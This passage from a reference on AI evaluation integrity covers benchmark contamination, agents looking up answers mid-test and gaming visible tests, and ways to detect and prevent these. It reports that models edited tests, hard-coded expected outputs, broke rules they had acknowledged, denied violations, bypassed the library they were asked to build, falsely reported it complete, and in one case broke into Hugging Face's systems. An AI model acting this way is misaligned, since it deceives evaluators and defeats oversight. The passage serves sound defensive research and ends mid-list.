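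OpenAI published one example for each model and didn't report how many tasks each could recite. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions, but readers can't work out how much of a score of 80.9% came from memory. OpenAI said it dropped the benchmark because of the two problems combined. Many of the remaining tasks depended on unstated details, so further gains increasingly measured how much a model had seen in training.

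Anthropic kept using the benchmark and tried to remove the contaminated tasks instead. According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model compared each solution with the reference and estimated the probability that the system had memorised it. It looked for identical code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any model's solution to a task looked memorised, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score, and repeated the calculation with stricter and looser thresholds. Anthropic argues that contamination doesn't explain the new model's gains. The check is good at finding copied code, but it could miss a model that remembers a hidden requirement, as GPT-5.2 did with edit_only, and writes its own code to meet it.

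### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Under the same questioning, models had shown fewer and milder signs of recall on its tasks, and none could recite a complete fix. But SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of software projects, and it soon had similar problems. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

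In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken. A separate review, with five engineers on each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier independent audit of the full set, which rated 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

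Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. In the review by agents, these made up 4.1% of the benchmark. The other broken tasks, about 23% of the benchmark, had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were vague or misleading. If no honest system could pass those, an honest system could score at most about 77%, but models had reached 80.3%. Some models must therefore have passed such tasks, either by guessing what the tests required or by remembering it, and the audit doesn't show which.

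In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. This would have helped with both benchmarks, because people quoted their scores for months before anyone published these problems.

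### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. Developers usually look for shared runs of text. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for matching sequences of 13 words or word parts, and for GPT-4, for matching strings of 50 characters. The verifier can use the matches to identify leaked questions and score the clean ones separately. But a match may be only a common phrase, or a question without its answer, and the clean questions may be harder or easier than the rest.

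The search is much less useful when it finds nothing, because filters can miss most duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues ran five published or standard filters on the CodeForces duplicates they had found. The best one removed 6.5% of them, and all five together removed 10.9%. On the MBPP duplicates they added two filters designed for code, and all seven together removed only 0.6%. Developers can miss even exact copies. In the same search, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set, word for word, in data that Olmo 3's developers had used for reinforcement learning. The developers have since corrected this.

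A case from July 2026 shows how reworded test questions can get into training data by accident. The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model with 30 billion parameters, wanted to train it on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. This is common and legitimate as long as the test questions stay out. But GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, has no practice questions. Its publishers released the whole test as one file with the default label "train". The developers' software selected data by label, so it reworded all the GPQA questions and added them to the training data in English and in German translation.

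*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how reworded GPQA questions got into the model's training data by mistake. The developers tracked benchmark scores throughout training and saw nothing unusual. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the reworded questions were added. Other scores rose by similar amounts over the same period, including a gain of 18.3 points on HumanEval. The full set of practice questions that included the GPQA items made up only about 0.05% of the data in that stage of training. Without a copy of the model trained without the leaked questions, it's impossible to tell how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak.

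Outsiders found the problem shortly after release by reading the published dataset. If the developers had kept their data private, probably nobody would have noticed. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly warn, writing about Olmo 3, that it would be unfair to think worse of a developer because its openness let others find the contamination.

After an audit, the Soofi developers found that the same error had let in three more benchmarks, none of which they had used in their own evaluation. They withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated every model's average without them, and published a corrected dataset. Their software now accepts data only from a list that they check against each benchmark's original publication. They have also started searching the final training data for text that overlaps with their tests. The list should prevent this error in future, but the overlap search would probably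 have missed it because the GPQA questions had been reworded and half were in German.

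## Stopping agents from looking up answers during the test

Agents can look up answers during a test, even to questions that appear in no training data. Date comparisons and searches of the training data can't detect this, because they only cover what the system knew before the test began. A held-out set prevents it only if the verifier also blocks the agent's access to everything that reveals the answers.

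### Where agents find answers

The best-documented cases come from tests of hacking and programming. Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each, the agent must break into or analyse software and submit the secret string, or flag, hidden inside. Competitors often post walkthroughs after a competition. CAISI, the NIST centre whose logs Hamin and Edelman searched, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up walkthroughs online and submitted the flags in them.

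Agents can find the answers to coding benchmarks in newer versions of the same code. In CAISI's logs, OpenAI's o3 downloaded the current code of projects in SWE-bench Verified, and that code already contains the fixes. The copy of the project that comes with the task can also reveal the fix if it still includes the project's record of later changes.

Whole benchmarks are online too. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, has copies of many, and anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload an unrestricted copy.

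Agents can find some leaked answers without an internet connection. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file left in the test environment by mistake. Even a small clue can prompt an agent to search for the answer. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by Jain for the coding-tool company Cursor, describes a task built on a bug from 2019. The test machine had a newer copy of the program, so the bug didn't occur. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and started searching for the fix.

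Hamin and Edelman sorted what they found into their two categories, solution contamination and grader gaming:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Category | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in the code to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
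| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed a server without using the intended security flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The percentages are lower bounds, and the two for looking up answers are based on very few cases. CAISI found four cases on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On SWE-bench Verified, where five models each tried 498 tasks once, it found two cases, both by o3. The rate for o3 alone was therefore 0.4%, which is higher than the average over all five models because CAISI found no cases by the other four.

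### Three audits, from 0.1% to 37%

Two audits from July 2026 make the problem look far more common. AISI counted every forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut that models tried in its hacking tests, whether or not it worked. The count includes attacks on computers that weren't the target, as well as looking up answers. AISI published the rates as charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

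The highest figure comes from the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. The agents had web search and up to 30 minutes for each challenge, and in the main condition they were not told to avoid looking for solutions. They passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). In 78 of those passes (37.1%), the agent had searched for the solution or looked for the flag in its own test environment. By this definition, all but one model cheated at least once. Only the other 132 passes, 26.1% of all runs, count as solved.

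| | CAISI | AISI | Kouremetis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Lookup that led to a correct answer | Any attempt at a prohibited or out-of-scope action | Any pass with a sign of lookup |
| Share of what | All runs | All runs | Passes |
| Network access | Open, through general programming tools | Open in at least some tests | Open, with search tools supplied |
| Rule against lookup | None on Cybench | Rules set limits for each task | None in the main condition |
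| Detection | Several AI reviewers, then people | An AI monitor, checked against known cases | AI judge, pattern matching, then people |
| Result | 0.3% on Cybench, 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% to 14.1% | 37.1% |

The choice of denominator explains little of the gap between CAISI's and Dreadnode's figures. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of all its runs, still about 50 times CAISI's figure for the same benchmark.

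The standard of evidence matters more. CAISI counted a run only if the agent had used what it found to solve the task, and a person checked every case. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted searches that named the challenge or the competition, even without proof that the agent had opened a solution, so some of their 78 agents may have searched, found nothing useful and solved the challenge themselves. An April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, shows how much a stricter standard can change the result. It found that agents had cheated in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

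The models and their tools also differed. Most of the models in CAISI's logs were older, and they had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode gave newer models a search function.

The absence of a rule can't explain this gap, because CAISI's Cybench instructions didn't forbid looking up solutions either. But it may help explain why Dreadnode saw more attempts than AISI. Dreadnode's agents cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs with no rule, 18.6% with a rule and 8.5% with a stricter rule. The last figure is within AISI's range, though the comparison is only approximate because the tasks and definitions were different.

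To correct a score, a verifier needs to know how often agents succeeded in looking up answers. How often they tried is more useful for deciding how well to secure the next test, since an attempt that failed this time may work for a more capable model.

### Search-time contamination

Agents that answer questions by searching the web can find the test's answers by accident. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, gave this problem its name. The researchers tested three Perplexity search agents and logged every source the agents retrieved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, the agents retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark for about 3.4% of questions. In some cases, an agent worked out its own answer, saw a different one in the dataset and switched to that one.

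The agents did better on these questions than on the rest, but the questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. CAISI's *Background* describes this as a 15% fall in performance, which makes it sound much larger than it was, because the fall applied only to the contaminated questions. If it means 15 percentage points, the effect on the whole exam is about 3.4% of 15, or half a point. That is enough to reorder closely matched models, but it would hardly change an assessment of what a model can do.

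Blocking one site doesn't remove every copy. Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages published before each benchmark came out, reasoning that nobody should need later pages to answer the questions. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, were lower than with unrestricted search, so later pages had been helping. Some of those pages may have been legitimate sources, though, and the date filter misses pages without a recorded date.

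In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face to exam-preparation sites, question banks and forums. They used six sets of medical questions and distinguished three levels of leak. In the mildest, the search results link to the benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. In the next, the agent opens a page with the question's wording or its source but no answer. In the worst, the page has both the question and the answer.

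The main agent tested, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, found the answer to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark, but only 2.7% of those in MedQA. The rate also depends heavily on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA.

Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by at most 4%. The inflation formula from the start of this reference, c(r − b), shows why the effect can be so small even when a quarter of the answers leak. On MedMCQA, c was 0.24. The agent was right about 97.5% of the time (r) when the only kind of leak in the pages it opened was the answer itself. When it had only seen links, it was right about 84% of the time, which can stand in for b. If those rates hold for all the leaked questions, the inflation is 0.24 × (0.975 − 0.84), or about 3 points. The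 same leaks would raise scores far more on a test that the agent would otherwise fail.

### Restricting the network and removing later code

The effect can be much larger on coding benchmarks. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended and then abandoned. The auditor, which wasn't told which runs had passed, concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out, mostly on the public web and sometimes in the project's own history.

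Jain then repeated the test after removing the history from the agent's copy of the project and blocking all network access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point. If OpenAI's audit is right about the benchmark's unfair tasks, an honest system could reach only about 77%. Opus 4.8's first score was well above that limit, and its second was below it.

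Restrictions can also change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% with open access and Opus 4.6 scored 76.3%. With the restrictions, Composer 2.5 fell to 71.6% and Opus 4.6 to 76.1%. A buyer who relied on the open test would have picked the model that was worse at fixing the bugs unaided.

The company that ran the study sells coding tools and prefers its own private benchmark, but its own model had the largest drop in score on SWE-Bench Pro, so the result hardly favors the company. Part of each model's drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. The restrictions also don't stop a model from using fixes it remembers from training.

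A verifier can restrict network access with a blocklist, which bans particular sites, or an allowlist, which permits only particular sites. A blocklist works only for leaks the verifier knows about, and copies of a popular benchmark keep turning up in new places. An allowlist is safer, but the verifier has to check what the permitted sites contain. For example, a service that supplies software packages may offer a newer version of the code the agent has to repair. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the centre is moving its coding tests fully offline. Its hacking tests will still allow package installation and access to a short list of approved sites.

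The verifier also needs to remove solution files and any record of later changes from the test environment. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed such records from the environments they distribute, but Jain was using older copies. Anyone who downloaded a benchmark before a fix like this needs to update their copy.

Agents may also attack the restrictions themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of hacking ability to look for the test's solutions. In a less serious case at AISI, a model tried to get into the institute's own evaluation systems and set off a security alert. A configuration error had made the task impossible, so verifiers should confirm that every task has a legitimate solution before giving it to a capable agent.

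### Writing rules that agents follow

Telling the agent not to look up answers takes almost no effort. Kouremetis and colleagues ran every model under three sets of instructions. One did not mention cheating. The standard set told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's own files. The strictest set listed the prohibited actions in detail and included warnings that someone was monitoring the test and that the agent would automatically fail for breaking the rules, even if it submitted a correct flag.

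| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Cheated passes | Runs solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 78 of 210 | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 30 of 204 | 36.0% |
| Strictest | 8.5% | 11 of 185 | 34.4% |

(The standard row covers 21 models, because one model stopped almost at once under those instructions.)

The last column shows that the rules removed cheated passes and also led agents to solve more challenges legitimately, presumably because they worked on problems they would otherwise have looked up. The clearest example is Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 19 of the 23 challenges without a rule, but only 8 of them cleanly. Under the standard rule it solved 20, all cleanly.

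Under the strictest rule, Opus 4.8 solved 14 challenges. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance, so a drop of six is slightly more than they would expect. The drop may still be luck, since the study tested 22 models, but a threatening prompt could also discourage legitimate approaches that resemble forbidden ones. A verifier who uses such a prompt should check whether it does.

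Rules also worked better against some kinds of lookup than others. Agents searched the web for solutions in 161 runs with no rule and in 25 with the strictest one. But the number of runs in which they looked for the answer in their own environment rose from 15 to 20, and seven models that hadn't done this before did so. In seven cases under the strictest instructions, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. These results support Angulo and colleagues' decision not to count instructions alone as a safeguard.

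A rule against looking up answers can forbid honest work if it is too broad. In CVE-Bench, agents have to exploit a known security flaw. CAISI's old instructions banned looking up further details of the flaw but didn't make clear that agents could download the vulnerable program's source code, as human researchers routinely do. The new instructions allow this and ban only published analyses and attack code. CAISI found that the clearer rules also reduced false alarms when it reviewed the runs.

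A verifier who states a rule has to enforce it. Otherwise, models that follow the rule score lower than those that ignore it, and the ranking partly measures how readily each model breaks the rule.

### Why asking the agent doesn't work

The easiest check would be to ask the agent afterwards whether it broke any rules. AISI tried this and found that models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but that wouldn't make their answers more useful.

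Many models write out their reasoning as they work, but reading it is only a little better. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of the cases AISI detected. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of cases, because the model controls when it writes reasoning. A written plan to look up the answer is good evidence, but the verifier learns very little from the absence of one.

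### Reviewing transcripts

An agent's actions are easier to establish than its thoughts, because the transcript records every search and command. But Dreadnode's runs contained about 85,000 tool calls, far too many for people to read.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives the first reading to AI models:

1. CAISI writes a list of the known ways to cheat on a benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count.
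2. Several reviewer models each receive the list, the transcript, the score and the intended solution.
3. Each reviewer names any cheating it finds, points to the messages concerned and rates its confidence from 1 to 10.
4. The system averages the ratings and reports cases with an average of at least 5.
5. People check the reported cases of successful cheating.

Giving the reviewer the intended solution turned out to be important. Hacking challenges hide flags in many different places, so a reviewer that doesn't know the intended route can easily mistake it for a shortcut. CAISI also advises starting with reviewers that report too many cases, since people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the reviewers miss.

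Kouremetis and colleagues inspected several hundred transcripts by hand and found that their AI judge often overlooked cheating in those with more than 100 messages. They added a simple program that searched for patterns that suggested cheating, such as the name of a competition in a web search, and had the judge look again wherever the two disagreed. People settled the remaining disagreements. Wang and colleagues compared their own detector with human labels on one benchmark. It found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

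A verifier should make this kind of comparison before relying on a reviewer, because a low rate of detected cheating may only mean that the reviewer is poor at detecting it. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* announces joint guidance with AISI and other evaluators on building and testing such tools. Outsiders can also help if the verifier publishes the transcripts. SWE-bench publishes the transcripts for its leaderboard results, so when users discovered that agents could read future code changes, they could check which results this had affected.

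### Rescoring after a leak

Once the verifier has found the affected runs, the simplest correction is to mark them wrong. This is a reasonable penalty for breaking a stated rule, but it underestimates ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without help. Leaving their scores unchanged usually overestimates it. By Jain's figures, if Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes, marking them all wrong would cut its score from 87.1% to about 32%. It scored 73.0% when it had to work without access to the fixes, so it could solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer.

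The best correction is to close the leak and rerun the affected tasks. Anthropic did this for BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require extensive web searching. In February 2026 it reported that a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 86.81%. An improved detector then flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic added the sources to its blocklist and reran the 11 questions, and the agents got 8 right. In March it corrected the score to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have given 85.94%.

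For a single agent on the same benchmark, Anthropic took the quicker route of marking three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it had used a blocklist and an AI review of every transcript from the beginning, but a better detector later found three more cases. All of these corrections are tiny, but they show that one round of blocking and review wasn't enough, even for a developer that was looking for the problem.

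Rerunning a task can itself introduce bias, because agents vary from run to run and some would fail the second time with or without the leak. This hardly matters for 11 questions, but when a leak affects a large part of the test, it is safer to rerun the whole test under the new restrictions.

### When the test should allow searching

Cutting off the web also stops agents from doing things that people do in real work. CAISI's agents mostly used their connection to install software. In hacking tests they also read documentation and consulted a public database of factored numbers, which human competitors could do as well. If a test is meant to measure how much harm an attacker could do with a model, banning search could make the model look safer than it is. For this reason, AISI allows internet access in some of its realistic hacking exercises and accepts the extra work of checking for cheating.

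An offline score would also be a poor guide for buyers of a product that gets most of its ability from search. In Han and colleagues' tests, one of the Perplexity agents scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain.

Han and colleagues recommend testing agents that can search the web mainly on benchmarks designed for search, such as BrowseComp. The agent is supposed to find the answers online, and only copies of the benchmark itself are off limits. For hacking tests, the benchmark CTFusion uses live challenges whose solutions nobody has published yet, so the agent can safely have full web access until the first walkthrough appears.

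The verifier has to state in the published result whether agents had network access. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which to use. CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts.

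## Testing programs against checks the agent can read

An agent with no network access can still find answers in the tests. In a coding task, the agent writes a program and the verifier grades it by running tests. Each test gives the program an input and compares its output with the expected one. Agents can often read some of these tests, including the expected outputs, then run them and revise the program until it passes.

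NIST treats information as improper if it would not be available in the real setting that the evaluation imitates. By that standard, an agent may read visible tests, because human programmers routinely do so. Reading them becomes a problem when the agent uses them to avoid writing the program.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, which is the middle value once the numbers are in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The agent can read three tests. The median of 3, 1, 2 should be 2, the median of 5 alone should be 5, and the median of 4, 1, 3, 2 should be 2.5. This function passes all three:

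```
def median(numbers):
    stored = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (5,): 5, (4, 1, 3, 2): 2.5}
    return stored[tuple(numbers)]
```

The function looks up the list in a table and returns the stored answer. It crashes on any other list, even the same three numbers in a different order. It scores 100% on the visible tests and 0% on hidden tests with new lists.

An honest mistake can also pass the tests. A function that returns the average instead of the median passes all three, because the two happen to be equal for each list.

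### Tests written by the agent

Many agents write tests for their own code. If an agent misunderstands the task, its code and tests will share the mistake. For example, an agent that thinks the median of an even-length list is the lower of the two middle values will write a function that returns 2 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2, and a test that expects 2. The test passes, although the correct median is 2.5. Tests like this can catch slips such as crashes and typing errors, but passing them shows only that the code does what the agent expected. The agent also decides which cases to leave out.

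In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) measured how much such tests can miss. They gave two commercial coding agents a working table component for web pages and asked for an equivalent in a different programming framework. In six runs, the agents had no access to the researchers' 222 tests and checked their work with their own tests. Each finished program failed between 33 and 74 of the 222. One agent considered testing in a real browser, which would have revealed most of the failures, but decided its own tests covered the logic.

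The risk grows when an agent writes an entire benchmark. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, including the tasks and the scoring program. The agents could have invented favourable responses, so the researchers collected new ones from every model before the final scoring. They also included models that the agents couldn't query. These checks expose invented data and overfitting to familiar models, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't fully audit the scoring code.

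### Tests that contradict the task

Most coding benchmarks can't show how often agents game tests, because an agent may also pass by solving the task. *ImpossibleBench*, a paper submitted to a 2026 conference, takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and alters the tests to contradict the written task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected output, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. A program that follows the written task fails both versions, so an agent that passes must have gamed the tests.

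A language model wrote the alterations. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original fix and on an empty one, and discarded any alteration that let either pass. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts at each task. They were told to follow the written task, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve much less code.

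The agents used four methods, and each has a fairly simple technical remedy:

| What the agent did | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Edited the test | Grading with the verifier's own copy of the tests |
| Recognised the test input and returned the expected output | Test inputs the agent has not seen |
| Returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything | Converting the output to plain text or numbers before comparing it |
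| Counted how often the test called the function and changed the answer accordingly | Restarting the program for each test |

The researchers also varied the conditions. These are the results for GPT-5 on conflicting tasks:

| Change | Benchmark | Share of tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% |
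| A command for stopping and asking a human to step in | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% |

The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the task and also to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so some of the gaming under those instructions may have been an attempt to obey. The stop command reduced gaming much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the OpenAI models.

Hiding the tests brought successful gaming close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored scores on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, which was the Claude models' main method of gaming. It didn't stop agents from recognising test inputs.

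AI reviewers reading the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the tasks are more complicated. In one case, Opus 4.1 wrote the correct fix and then reversed it to satisfy the altered test, saying that this kept the program compatible with older code, and the reviewer accepted the explanation.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the cause using eight evaluations of their own, including puzzles with one wrong test. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms, with the largest increase in coding tasks. Part of the increase may come from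 greater ability, because some of the models without this training couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to game them.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

Visible tests rarely contradict the task in practice. More often they are correct but leave a lot out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the score on such tests can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 tasks range from a small program for reading data files (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

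Each task has two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the written specification, and the reference solution passes both sets. The gap is

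Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with several coding agents. Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between the two. The gap also grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, the level only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Length is only a rough guide, since it explained about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

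One agent's C compiler used a lookup table like the median table, but larger. A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that recognised each test program and produced the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

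Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table over the compiler. A developer who generates many candidate programs and keeps the one that scores best on visible tests can therefore select for gaming without intending to.

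Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad, because by their own count deliberate exploits like this one were rare. Most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table, so the program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. That looks more like poor design than gaming. Combining features is also harder than building each one, so even an honest programmer could do worse on the hidden tests. The gap is therefore a good measure of how much the visible score overstates the quality of the finished program, but it is a poor guide to how often agents cheat.

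Showing the agent more tests didn't reliably help. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

### A perfect score with the library switched off

A program can also pass every test without being what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, the agents had to deliver a library, which is code that other programs can reuse. A table component is visible only when a program displays it, so the tests ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

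In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run the 222 tests as often as they liked. They could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demonstration page used the library for four main functions, such as sorting and resizing columns.

| Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library for at least one function |
|---|---|---|
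| Without the tests, both agents (6 runs) | 148–189 | 0 |
| With the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 (6 runs) | 222 | 2 |
| With the tests, GPT-5.5 (6 runs) | 161–222 | 5 |

(In the run that scored 161, the agent never used the tests. The other five scored 221 or 222.)

To confirm the finding, the researchers replaced parts of the library with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, because the agent had written a second copy of the feature into the demonstration page. In a Claude run that did use its library, the same change broke 12 of the 29 tests. Another GPT-5.5 run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library, and reported that the library was complete.

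Ma and colleagues say the agents weren't cheating, since the tests were fair and the agents couldn't read them. This reference still counts it as specification gaming, because the score was supposed to measure the library. Once the agents treated passing as the goal, they produced work with flaws the tests couldn't detect. The study covers only one task and two agents, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a simple way to check any verifier is to switch off the part of the program that should be doing the work and run the tests again. If the score doesn't change, the tests don't measure that part.

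### Labels that the submitted program could read

Hidden tests protect a score only if neither the agent nor the program it submits can reach them. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* In one task, the agent had to train the smallest neural network that could reach a required accuracy on positions from the game Connect-3. The software that prepared the agent's workspace had left the held-out positions and their correct labels there. During grading, the verifier called the agent's prediction function on those positions.

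The function could have opened the label file and returned its contents. It would then have had perfect accuracy and, because it contained no network, the maximum reward for small size. The audit showed that the labels were exposed but found no evidence that the agent used them, so Shao and colleagues don't call the score misleading. Their fix is to create and keep the held-out data inside an isolated grading step, and to leave no test inputs, labels or anything derived from them in the workspace.

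Exposures like this were common in AutoLab. The audit found some shortcut to a score in 24 of the 36 tasks, though several agents completed such tasks honestly. In a task about joining two database tables, for example, the expected number of matches was in a file, but the agent wrote a genuine solution anyway. In a SWE-Bench Pro task, however, an agent found the finished fix and the hidden tests in its environment, ran the tests and submitted the fix as its own.

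### Building checks that are harder to game

Hidden tests are safest when the verifier draws them after the agent has submitted its program, for the same reason that an auditor draws inputs after the developer has finalized a model. Ma and colleagues' agents never saw the tests' code, but one of them ran the suite 114 times and could use each result to decide what to change. A verifier who wants to give agents feedback can split the tests, as Kaggle splits its data, and keep one part for the final score.

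A program can easily generate new inputs, but each one needs a correct answer, which can come from running a trusted reference solution on the same input. If the submitted function is wrong on 10% of random lists, testing it on 50 of them will almost certainly reveal the error. Random lists might never include an empty one, however, so whoever writes the verifier should add unusual cases by hand. The reference solution also has to be correct, and the agent must not be able to call it.

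Without a reference, the verifier can check a property that every correct answer must have. Reordering a list should not change its median, and adding 10 to every number should raise the median by 10. The stored table fails both checks. The function that returns the average passes both, so the verifier needs a more specific check, such as whether at least half the numbers are no larger than the returned value and at least half are no smaller. The average fails this check on the list 1, 2, 9, because it is 4 and only one of the three numbers is 4 or more. The function that returns the lower of two middle values would still pass.

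The tests also need checking, which the verifier can do by writing several deliberately broken programs and seeing whether the tests reject them. This is called mutation testing. For the median function, one broken version might return the largest number, another the middle number without sorting the list first, and a third the average. The three visible tests reject the first two and accept the third, so the suite needs another test. The list 1, 2, 9 would work because its median is 2 and its average is 4. The broken programs should also include an empty submission, since Shao and colleagues found a benchmark that gave full marks for a chapter summary the agent had never written.

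Finally, the verifier should grade in a separate environment:

1. The verifier copies the submitted program, and nothing else from the agent's workspace, to a clean machine.
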